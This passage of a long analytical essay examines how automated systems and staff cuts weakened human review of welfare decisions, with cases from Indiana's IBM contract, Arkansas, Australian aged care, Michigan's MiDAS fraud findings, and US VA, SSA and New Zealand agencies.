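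The system affected new applicants and existing recipients differently. People who left food stamps in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere, and their disability rate was 5.1% higher. New recipients in the automated counties were also poorer than new recipients elsewhere, so the applicants who dropped out were probably the better-off ones. Wu and Meyer think people with little need give up when an application becomes a nuisance, while people in great need apply anyway but may later fail to get through a renewal.

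Across the two groups combined, the average person on food stamps became slightly poorer. The new system was removing some of the poorest recipients, but an official looking only at that average might conclude that it was directing aid to the people who needed it most. The state did get some of what it wanted, since overpayments fell sharply compared with the rest of the country after 2008 and some of the people kept out were probably ineligible.

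The study can't show how many of the people who left were still entitled to benefits. It also can't separate the effect of losing caseworkers from the effects of jammed phones and lost faxes, and Wu and Meyer blame all three. The results are less certain than they appear in the table because whole regions switched at once. After allowing for this, Wu and Meyer found that the short-run effects on food stamps and TANF were statistically significant only by a weaker standard, and the effect on Medicaid was not significant.

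Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, also fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties, although IBM had no role in that programme. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers had been telling people about other programmes they could claim.

### How the contract ended

Senior officials were slow to see any of this. In May 2008 the agency's head, Mitch Roob, told legislators that it was serving more people, and faster, than ever before. That same month 500 people packed a town hall meeting in Muncie to hear recipients describe losing their benefits. In October another senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey, and in December Daniels called the system "far better than what preceded it". *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016), the state Supreme Court's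 first ruling on the contract, records the officials' statements, and The Nation describes the meeting.

Roob's successor, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems in March 2009, including long waits, wrongly labelled scans and high staff turnover. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid also wrote to complain. In September the state chose a "hybrid" system that moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where people could meet staff face to face. It told IBM on 15 October it was ending the contract.

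IBM blamed the recession, the floods of 2008 and the state, which had expanded the work 11 times. These were real burdens, but the contract had procedures for IBM to request changes in an economic downturn or disaster, and IBM had not used them. A company spokesman's explanation to the Los Angeles Times was that "there weren't enough caseworkers".

The hybrid system was still heavily automated, and ACS kept its share of the work under a new eight-year contract worth US$638 million. Wrongful food stamp refusals and closures fell to 4% in fiscal 2010, less than half the national average. Advocates for recipients credited the return of caseworkers, while Daniels credited the freedom to replace a contractor that performed badly. The two changes happened at about the same time, so the error rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

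Indiana and IBM sued each other in May 2010. The courts first awarded IBM about US$62.7 million. Vaidik's appeal court then held that IBM had failed at the most basic part of the job, getting help to poor people on time, and in 2016 the state Supreme Court agreed that its breach was serious enough to justify ending the contract. A trial judge set the state's damages at US$128 million, subtracted about US$49.5 million that Indiana owed for equipment and for taking over IBM's subcontracts, and ordered IBM to pay US$78.2 million. The Supreme Court upheld that amount in June 2019 in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019).

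Nearly all of the damages, US$125 million, were for the extra cost of the hybrid system. One judge, Geoffrey Slaughter, dissented because IBM had never agreed to provide the additional staff and office space that the hybrid needed. If he was right, much of that money covered human contact that the original plan had left out. The US$125 million is more than a third of the US$341 million that Main had expected to save over ten years. The full cost may have been higher, because the contract capped this kind of damages at US$125 million.

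### Arkansas keeps the nurse and removes her judgement

After Arkansas adopted its formula in 2016, nurses still visited patients at home but could no longer add hours for needs the formula didn't count. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed and eating, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

Even a long questionnaire can leave out an obvious need. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who represented patients, has described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The answer was literally correct, but it made the patient look healthier. A nurse setting the hours herself would have seen that the foot was missing and allowed for it.

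The software also had errors that came to light only because patients sued. The company that installed it had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. A separate coding error affected people with cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of patients the wrong hours, usually too few. Nurses had been seeing these patients all along, but a nurse who thought the hours were too low couldn't tell whether a bug or the policy was the cause. When nurses set the hours themselves, they would have noticed a strange result because it conflicted with their own judgement.

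In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change. A properly announced formula with the same coding errors could have survived that challenge.

### Australia's aged-care assessors lose their override

In November 2025, just over two years after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, Australia adopted a similar arrangement for Support at Home, which pays for care and household help for older people. An assessor enters details of a person's health and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. According to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025), the government says this is not AI because the algorithm follows published rules. That description is fair, and it would also fit the Arkansas formula.

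HelloCare (2026) explains that assessors cannot change the classification level, even when they think it is wrong. Yet they are legally the ones who decide it. According to talking points released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), assessors make the classification decision under delegated powers, but only by the methods that the rules prescribe. The review share is therefore 100% on paper, since a person formally makes every decision, but the review is token because the assessor has no authority to reach a different answer.

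Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. But a guide for assessors dated May 2025, about a year after that budget, still said they could accept or adjust the tool's results. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final version a betrayal of what the group intended, HelloCare (2026) reports.

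The case for removing the override resembles Main's complaint about 2,000 ways of working. The tool is supposed to make assessments consistent across the country, and if each assessor could adjust the result, two people with the same needs might get different funding. Requiring assessors to give written reasons for an override, and having someone check them, could address this. Removing the override gives people with the same answers the same funding, which is fair only if the answers cover what matters.

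The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm does not replace assessors' input but "relies on" it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). His department has blamed wrong results on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Some results probably are wrong for that reason, and better training would help, but it would not help a person whose assessor answered every question correctly and who still got a level that was plainly too low.

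Requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, and the department has added a way to escalate disputed cases, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. It is also letting assessors reopen and amend assessments, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* consider a workaround. Amending helps if the assessor made a mistake, but if the answers were accurate, the assessor can raise the funding only by distorting them, much as some American child welfare workers adjust the inputs to their risk tools. A bill that opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced in June 2026 would restore the override.

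Disability support is moving in a similar direction. Under a 2024 law, the National Disability Insurance Scheme is to replace budgets that planners build item by item with a total calculated from a standard needs assessment. A person will still carry out the assessment. How much of the plan a computer writes will depend on whether staff can depart from the calculated amount, which aged-care assessors can no longer do.

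### Two people with the same record

Suppose two people in Indiana are due to renew their food stamps. One refuses to send a payslip. The other faxes it three times, and all three copies disappear in Marion. Both records show only that no payslip arrived by the deadline. With only those records, a program has to treat the two people alike, and so does a human reviewer, however much experience or time she has.

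The same problem arises in home care. Two patients can give identical answers to 280 questions even though one has a daughter next door and the other has stairs to climb and nobody to call. If no question covers that difference, the formula can't account for it. The nurse who visited may remember it, but an official handling an appeal sees only the answers.

A reviewer can recover some of what the form or score left out by phoning the applicant or visiting the patient. She is then repeating the caseworker's job, later and with less information, and she needs the time and authority to act on what she hears. Few people who lose their benefits have lawyers to put pressure on the state, as the woman in Terre Haute did.

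Reviewers can't recover some of what the forms and scores leave out. A visit in September won't show how a patient was moving in March. Someone who gave up while on hold and never finished an application was never refused, so an auditor has no decision to examine. Wu and Meyer could detect such people only as a gap in enrolment between two groups of counties, long after anyone could have helped them.

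Even a successful appeal can come too late. Jamie Andree of Indiana Legal Services told The Nation that a Medicaid case might take a year to resolve in the applicant's favour, and that most people stop getting medical care while they wait.

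## Accusations issued without review in Michigan

Missing paperwork led Indiana's agency to refuse people benefits, and in Michigan it could lead to a finding of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, someone who didn't answer a questionnaire might learn months later that the state had fined them up to four times the disputed benefits and was about to garnish their wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ran these cases through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could take a case from the first suspicion to a seized tax refund without anyone examining it.

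MiDAS applied "logic trees", branching rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into code. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how they worked in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG*, issued in a lawsuit over the system.

### The agency before MiDAS

*States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares* (de la Garza, 2020) reports that the recession left the agency owing the federal government US$3.8 billion by late 2010. According to Bridge Michigan, auditors thought the agency's staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud and put the possible cost at US$158 million to US$278 million over three years. In its 2010 request for bids, the state said the new system's top priority was to "reduce the costs of operations".

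A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, told the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". Some of that reluctance may have been timidity, but some was probably staff recognising honest mistakes. CSG suggested that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it, with a manager approving any departure from the recommendation. That would have made it easier to agree with the software than to overrule it, but a person would still have seen each case. Instead, the agency let the software issue the findings itself.

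By then the agency had far fewer examiners. Published accounts of the layoffs disagree, and the reports from 2012 are the best guide. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012) reports that the agency let 177 temporary workers go on 31 August 2012 and planned to lay off 255 permanent employees on 1 October. These cuts, a year before MiDAS launched, would remove roughly a third of the workforce and leave about 800 people. A spokesman said they would save about US$35 million a year.

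Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one of the system's objectives was to eliminate more than 400 workers. At the time, the state instead attributed the layoffs to a drop in federal money for running the programme, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). Funding had fallen because caseloads had halved since 2009, and the temporary staff had joined to handle the recession. Some cuts would probably have happened even without the new system. But the state had signed the contract with FAST in August 2011, and an agency that expects software to do the work has less reason to try to keep its examiners.

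### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS flagged discrepancies between what employers reported and what claimants had told the agency, many of them about pay. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt later did with annual pay. Kevin Grifka earned US$9,407.13 before he lost his job in early February 2015. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency later claimed that he had earned US$723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work.

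Other discrepancies concerned why a job had ended, since people who quit generally couldn't claim benefits. Carmelita Colvin, a cleaner, thought her employer had laid her off, but the employer reported that she had quit. Her lawyer, Anthony Paris, told Undark that MiDAS automatically accepted the employer's version. When the employer finally testified in late 2019, she said she had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

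People the software flagged were sent a questionnaire, which they had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they had chosen paper. The software searched records going back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to check their online accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in Lawson's case, said the email telling her to log in didn't indicate that anything important was waiting. She also admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. The questionnaire left out the facts behind the suspicion, as well as a warning CSG had wanted that not answering would lead to a finding of fraud.

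Claimants who answered the questionnaire could also be found to have committed fraud, because some of its multiple-choice options produced that finding even if the claimant wrote that she had not meant to give false information. According to Bridge Michigan, one such option, "I needed the money", was still in use in March 2020. The software could not determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead the agency.

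If no answer arrived by the deadline, MiDAS recorded, usually at night, that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. It then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of the money due. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent demands for payment and intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

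The penalty made the debts much larger. For one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, MiDAS assigned identical earnings to 13 consecutive weeks and calculated an overpayment of US$362 for each, or US$4,706 in total. The penalty added four times that amount, US$18,824. Cole said she never received the questionnaires or the findings and learned of the debt from a letter around the summer of 2016. She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so the accusation may have been true, but the agency made it without knowing what she earned in any of those weeks.

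### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure, a 93% error rate, comes from a review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone. Staff confirmed fraud in 1,462 of them, Bridge Michigan reports. The reviewed cases were less than half of the 53,633 findings that the state first counted for the period. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which overstates the number of errors.

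The state's full review gave a lower rate and a larger total. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff re-examined 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The table also includes an earlier check, reported by local television station FOX 17 (2015), of cases the agency had withdrawn from appeal hearings.

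| Cases re-examined | Number | Fraud findings that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled back from hearings, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| First review, software alone, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, software alone, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, investigator involved, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, in the full review, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an article from the state's small-business association (SBAM). News reports usually say that about 40,000 people were falsely accused, but early in 2017 the agency had used that number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, guilty or not. Some people had more than one case. If the reversed findings were spread among people in the same way as the rest, they affected about 35,000 people, which is close to the usual figure.

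The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may still have had to repay the benefits, but they should not have faced the penalty.

The gap between 85% and 44% is the closest available comparison of Michigan's decisions with and without a human check, but it is imperfect because the state did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases it referred may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with, or more complicated facts. Both groups also leave out people who appealed, and the agency was reviewing its own decisions.

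The investigator's part could also be very small. Each case had a log that marked automatic steps with the word "batch." Employees had opened both of Cole's cases, but automatic steps took each one from pending to closed within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but Mendyk's log showed "batch" at the deciding steps, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appeared beside nearly every step. Her mail had come back undelivered and she later gave the agency a new address, but nobody sent her the questionnaire again.

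FAST and CSG argued that cases like these were human decisions. Lawson replied that staff involvement made no difference, because staff had to apply the same logic trees, which required them to find fraud when they received no answer. Much of what the state called human involvement was therefore a token review.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 partly human cases it had reviewed by May 2017. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had rested on averaged quarterly wages. An investigator using that method would make the same mistake as the software. In another 15%, staff had contacted the claimant and learned something new. A real check at the start could have caught many of these errors, so the 44% probably understates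 what properly equipped investigators could have done. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gap the investigators caused and how much came from the choice of cases.

### Why the errors did not stop the system

People who knew they were innocent tried to phone the agency. In one month of 2014, its line received more than 260,000 calls during business hours, and about 90% went unanswered, according to state auditors cited by Undark. The response rate had been similarly low in August 2012, before MiDAS existed, when staff answered fewer than a tenth of more than a million calls. Kenneth Hreha, an examiner the agency had just laid off at the time, told reporters he had to call 15 times about his own claim.

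Callers who reached someone did not necessarily get help. Collections staff told callers who asked about an appeal to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy forbade transfers between its toll-free numbers. The head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection. Another manager said her staff prepared files on bankrupt claimants for the attorney general's office without checking whether the fraud findings were valid. These details come from depositions in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

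Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him when the state took US$11,000 from his tax refund. He visited an office and called "probably hundreds of times". By the time someone answered, he had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. A university law clinic took up his case and a judge dismissed the charge, but by then he had declared bankruptcy, moved into a friend's basement and gone without some of his diabetes treatment.

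Missed deadlines also hid the errors from the agency. After 30 days, an unanswered finding became final, and the agency recorded it as a confirmed fraud and a debt to collect. By the state's later count, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings, while 62,784 were never appealed. Few of the accusations reached a judge who could have noticed the pattern. Hearings were also delayed by a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

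Meanwhile, MiDAS appeared to be bringing in much more money. In its first quarter of use, the state recovered US$63 million in overpayments, twice as much as in the previous quarter. The agency opened 26,882 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the usual number. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from about US$3 million to more than US$69 million in a little over a year, Charette writes. By 2016 the fund held about US$155 million, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and legislators had just taken US$10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

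A woman who had correctly received US$3,000 in benefits but never saw the questionnaire would be recorded as owing the state US$15,000 for fraud, made up of repayment and the fourfold penalty. If an examiner phoned first and cleared her, the agency would have only the cost of the call to record. Every working human check would therefore have made the system's results look worse. Michigan Public (2015) reported that in August 2015 officials were still saying MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud.

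Some of the penalties in the fund came from people who had committed fraud, and the agency often collected nothing from those it wrongly accused. It owed a refund in only 13% of the cases with some human involvement that were reversed by May 2017. Refunds from the full review totaled US$20.8 million, which is still more than half of what the 2012 layoffs saved in a year, before counting the cost of re-examining more than 60,000 findings.

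Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press show that MiDAS often issued accusations without all the information it needed because of a fault in importing data. Officials should have known about the fault more than a year before they acted, according to Government Technology.

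### Turning off the automatic findings

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, ordered staff to switch off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. She testified that employees had told her the system was finding fraud too often. James Harrison, a partner at FAST, told de la Garza that the state acted only when the issue had become big enough in the newspapers. In September, a US Department of Labor official told Moffett-Massey that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make fraud findings. She disputed this, saying the agency's staff had found no such limit.

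The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled one federal lawsuit early in 2017. Under the terms in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff review every potential fraud case, the agency sends notices by post as well as email, employers supply wages in a form the agency can match to a particular week, and the agency does not collect while an appeal is pending. Legislators had approved a bill in December 2016 to write the change into law, and de la Garza gives 2017 as the date of the law requiring staff to make fraud determinations. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

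The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, let a claim against officials proceed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). It held that any reasonable official would have known that taking people's property in the way the plaintiffs alleged was unlawful. Four years later, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it gave the last two officials immunity. The evidence by then showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no current benefits, and that the agency had sent them notices and offered appeals before it collected anything. The court held that no earlier case had clearly ruled out the forms, but did not decide whether they were constitutional.

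In 2017, an appeals court dismissed *Bauserman*, a separate suit in the state courts, because the claimants had missed another deadline, for seeking compensation. It let the case go ahead in 2019, and a judge approved a US$20 million settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people share the settlement, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

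Some collections continued. A law clinic told state senators in March 2020 that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people. The state's review had upheld 18,856 findings, so the dispute may partly be about whether that review was good enough. Kohl, who used to run the clinic, writes that the agency still treats a finding as final if the person didn't appeal in time, even if the notice never arrived.

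The law on fraud findings also left the agency free to stop payments on suspicion. When claims surged in spring 2020, MiDAS flagged about 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, and many people waited weeks or months for money. Organised fraud was a real threat, and state police thought criminals might have filed more than 100,000 false claims. But eligible people whose claims were frozen had no benefits to pay the rent, whether or not the state had accused them of fraud, and they often had to get through to the same overloaded phone line to have the money released.

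Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte in 2023 to replace MiDAS, and the new system, MiUI, went fully live on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that MiUI handles routine work such as first claims, weekly certifications and job-search records, which officials say will free staff to give complex cases individual attention. Claimants now certify every week instead of every two weeks, which will help catch overpayments early, but staff still need weekly wages from the employer to tell whether a mismatch is real.

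## Staff cut first, AI brought in afterwards

Michigan laid off unemployment staff after signing the contract for new software but before the software was running. In 2025 the US federal government cut jobs across its agencies without tying the cuts to any particular system. New Zealand and an English county council announced plans for job cuts in 2026. An agency that loses staff this way has fewer people to do much the same work, and AI is one way to cope.

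A check can disappear like this without anyone deciding to remove it. Unlike Robodebt's plan or the Arkansas rule, a headcount target doesn't mention checks. If the agency meets the target through voluntary departures, the checks it loses depend on who chooses to leave. Months later, another team proposes an AI tool and compares it with an office that is now short of staff and behind on its work. The tool looks like an improvement, and it may well be one. But the budget decision counted salaries, and the case for the tool starts from the smaller office, so neither accounts for the lost checks.

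Suppose ten examiners handle 100 claims a day and spend 45 minutes on each, 30 collecting evidence and 15 checking it. If three of them leave, the other seven have 31.5 minutes per claim. Collecting still takes 30, so only 1.5 minutes are left for checking. If the agency then adds an AI tool that cuts collecting to 20 minutes, the examiners have 11.5 minutes for checking. That is much more than they had right after the staff cut but about a quarter less than they had before it, and they now have to check the tool's work as well. If the tool cut collecting to 10 minutes, they would have 21.5 minutes for checking, more than they started with. Cutting staff and then adding AI does not have to weaken oversight, but an agency can't tell whether it has unless it measured how long examiners spent checking before the cut.

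### "Untenable" at the Agriculture Department

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Having a human in the loop means that a person supervises or approves what an AI system does. Rojas blamed cuts to staff and contractors, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

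Rojas was talking about IT and security work, such as monitoring the department's networks, not about decisions on benefits. The department funds food stamps, but state agencies decide who gets them. The remarks were also one official's view of what the department can afford, not an announced policy.

Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work on their own and report back, instead of having a person supervise each task. The agents would have "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run alone only in an agency that had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously, on the "zero-trust" principle that no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network.

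At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Phogat thought AI had made existing security measures much less reliable, and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, in that the adult stays responsible.

Rojas's limits make sense for network security, where much of the danger is that an agent does something outside its job. They would help much less with welfare, because an agent allowed only to refuse claims can still refuse the wrong ones, and someone has to look at the claims to catch the mistakes.

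### Fewer examiners for veterans' claims

Representative Nikki Budzinski told a congressional hearing on 13 July 2026 that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. About 600,000 claims were pending, and 80% were waiting for evidence. Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, said AI could help staff make faster and better decisions, but that a trained employee decided every disability claim. These accounts come from FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

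Figures on speed and accuracy support the department. MeriTalk reports that the average claim took 141.5 days at the start of the second Trump administration and 80.7 days by early 2026, and that accuracy reached 94.02%, the highest 12-month rate in two years. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), officials also told legislators in April that errors had not increased as the department used more AI.

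Budzinski replied that the tools often produce incorrect information and slow examiners down, making them feel more like an "unpaid software tester". She added that the department punishes staff who miss production targets. If so, taking time to correct the software may lower an examiner's own performance figures. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that in November employees described an automated tool whose mistakes could delay or deny benefits. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes veterans left without benefits after wrong decisions and long appeals.

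The accuracy rate overstates how often whole claims are decided correctly, because it applies to single medical issues and many veterans claim for several. If a claim has three issues and staff get each one right 94% of the time, they will get all three right only about 83% of the time. The War Horse gives the department's actual rate for whole claims as 84%, so about one in six contains a mistake. The problem is older than the cuts, since accuracy has been below the department's 98% target for more than a decade. These figures don't show that the cuts made decisions worse, but they don't rule it out either, since Hogan was writing months after the department reported its 94.02%.

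The VA had begun adopting AI before the cuts. The PACT Act, a 2022 law, widened eligibility, added to the department's workload and required it to modernise its claims systems. The VA listed 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The staff losses therefore made the department more dependent on automation it was already adopting. Thomas warned that errors by generative AI could be hard to detect because even its designers may not fully understand how it produces an answer.

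Orifici's assurance covered disability claims, but the VA has been granting some benefits to veterans' survivors with no human involvement since May 2020, although one of the PACT Act's principles is that automation "should not be end-to-end". Software reads the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, and writes the decision and the letter. It can only grant claims, and any it can't grant go to an employee. This protects survivors from an automated refusal, a protection Michigan's claimants lacked.

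The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a year of these grants. Of about 8,100 decisions, at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect. Most of the defects were in the paperwork, and the evidence usually supported the grant. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least US$2.7 million. In at least 7,000 cases, the notice left out findings in the survivor's favour, which bind officials who look at the claim later.

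An analyst reported in April 2020 that the software listed only the death certificate as evidence. Managers closed the report that month without changing anything. Later reviewers could easily miss the problem because their checklist for automated decisions covered much less than the one for decisions by staff. The VA still had its examiners during the year the inspectors reviewed, which ended in August 2024, so the 2025 cuts can't explain the weak check on this software.

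### How Social Security measures its phone waits

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American pensions and disability benefits, set a goal in March 2025 of cutting its staff by 7,000. By January 2026 it had lost about 7,500 employees, or 13% of its workforce, including more than 3,000 who served visitors and callers, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*.

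SSA moved its national phone line to a new platform in August 2024, before the cuts. The platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, according to *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general.

SSA's main public measure is the "average speed of answer". The agency offers to call people back if it expects them to wait more than five minutes, and it counts anyone who accepts straight away as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives the full-year averages, and the monthly figures come from the audit.

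| Fiscal 2025 | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min | 15.9 min |
| Wait on hold, without a callback | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min | 59 min |
| Wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min | 111 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million | 21.3 million |

Staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on the line and called back another 23.8 million. If the first group waited 59 minutes on average and the second group's wait is counted as zero, the overall average is about 17 minutes, close to the published figure. Including the actual wait for a callback raises the average to about 96 minutes. Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without any service.

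The auditors found that SSA's published figures were accurate by its own definition, and every measure in the table improved between January and September. Waiting at home for a callback is also easier than listening to hold music. The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress in June 2026 that the whole industry measures waits this way, according to *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. But SSA stopped publishing callback times in the summer of 2025. Its latest average is 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). That average doesn't show how long people waited for a callback.

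At least some of the improvement came from reassigning staff. The phone line's staff had fallen from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. In July SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Those employees did none of their usual work on the days they answered phones. SSA told the auditors it had seen no major problems in the field offices, but the auditors did not check this.

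Bisignano told Congress that technology had saved the equivalent of 2,500 years of work. Even by that estimate, it replaced the work of only about a third of the staff who left.

Moving experienced staff to an unfamiliar job can also leave an agency with people answering the phones who can't do much to help callers. Representative Don Beyer said that temporary phone staff used to get months of training and now reportedly got three hours. GovExec reported in February that the training material included advice to tell callers with suicidal thoughts that suicide was "one option". Bisignano said the agency had since changed it.

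Much less is known about callers who never reach a person. SSA surveys people after they speak to an employee, and 87% of those who responded in fiscal 2025 said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact. It doesn't offer that survey to people who dealt only with the automated system, though it reviews transcripts of those calls and takes comments through its website. If a caller accepts a wrong answer about a deadline and hangs up, the call would probably count as handled.

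Some people may have stopped applying. Americans filed 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to an Urban Institute analysis cited by Fortune (2026). Claimants' representatives told Fortune about long waits and calls sent to field offices that couldn't help. Nobody has shown that the phone system caused the drop, and it may have other causes. Still, the drop complicates one of the agency's successes, a 23% fall in the backlog of new disability claims since fiscal 2024, because a backlog also shrinks when fewer people apply.

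### New Zealand's law and Worcestershire's plan

On 19 May 2026 New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the public service would shrink by about 8,700 jobs, or 14%, to 55,000 by mid-2029. The government expects to save NZ$2.4 billion and is demanding faster adoption of AI, Newsday reports. According to The Spinoff, most agencies' operating budgets will fall by 2% in the first year and 5% in each of the next two. The total cut is nearly 12% if each reduction applies to the previous year's budget. Willis said that AI tools would "deliver better value for money", according to 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026).

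Ten days later Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions it specifies, "with appropriate safeguards". The bill became law on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). Crimp explains in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the government used urgency, a procedure that skips the committee stage when the public can comment.

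The job cuts did not lead to the bill, although the two were announced close together. The government had announced the change in its 2025 budget, a year before Willis's speech, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency*. However, New Zealand had been cutting public service jobs since late 2023. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, says the change will make support efficient and consistent "without undue drain on resources".

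Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026) describes the power as a way to automate more "rules-based" decisions from 1 July 2026. Many of these decisions are simple, and people may get their money sooner. But the words "any decision" are broad enough to cover refusals and cuts as well as grants. The ministry says it will not use generative AI, but this does not remove the main risk, since Robodebt used simple arithmetic.

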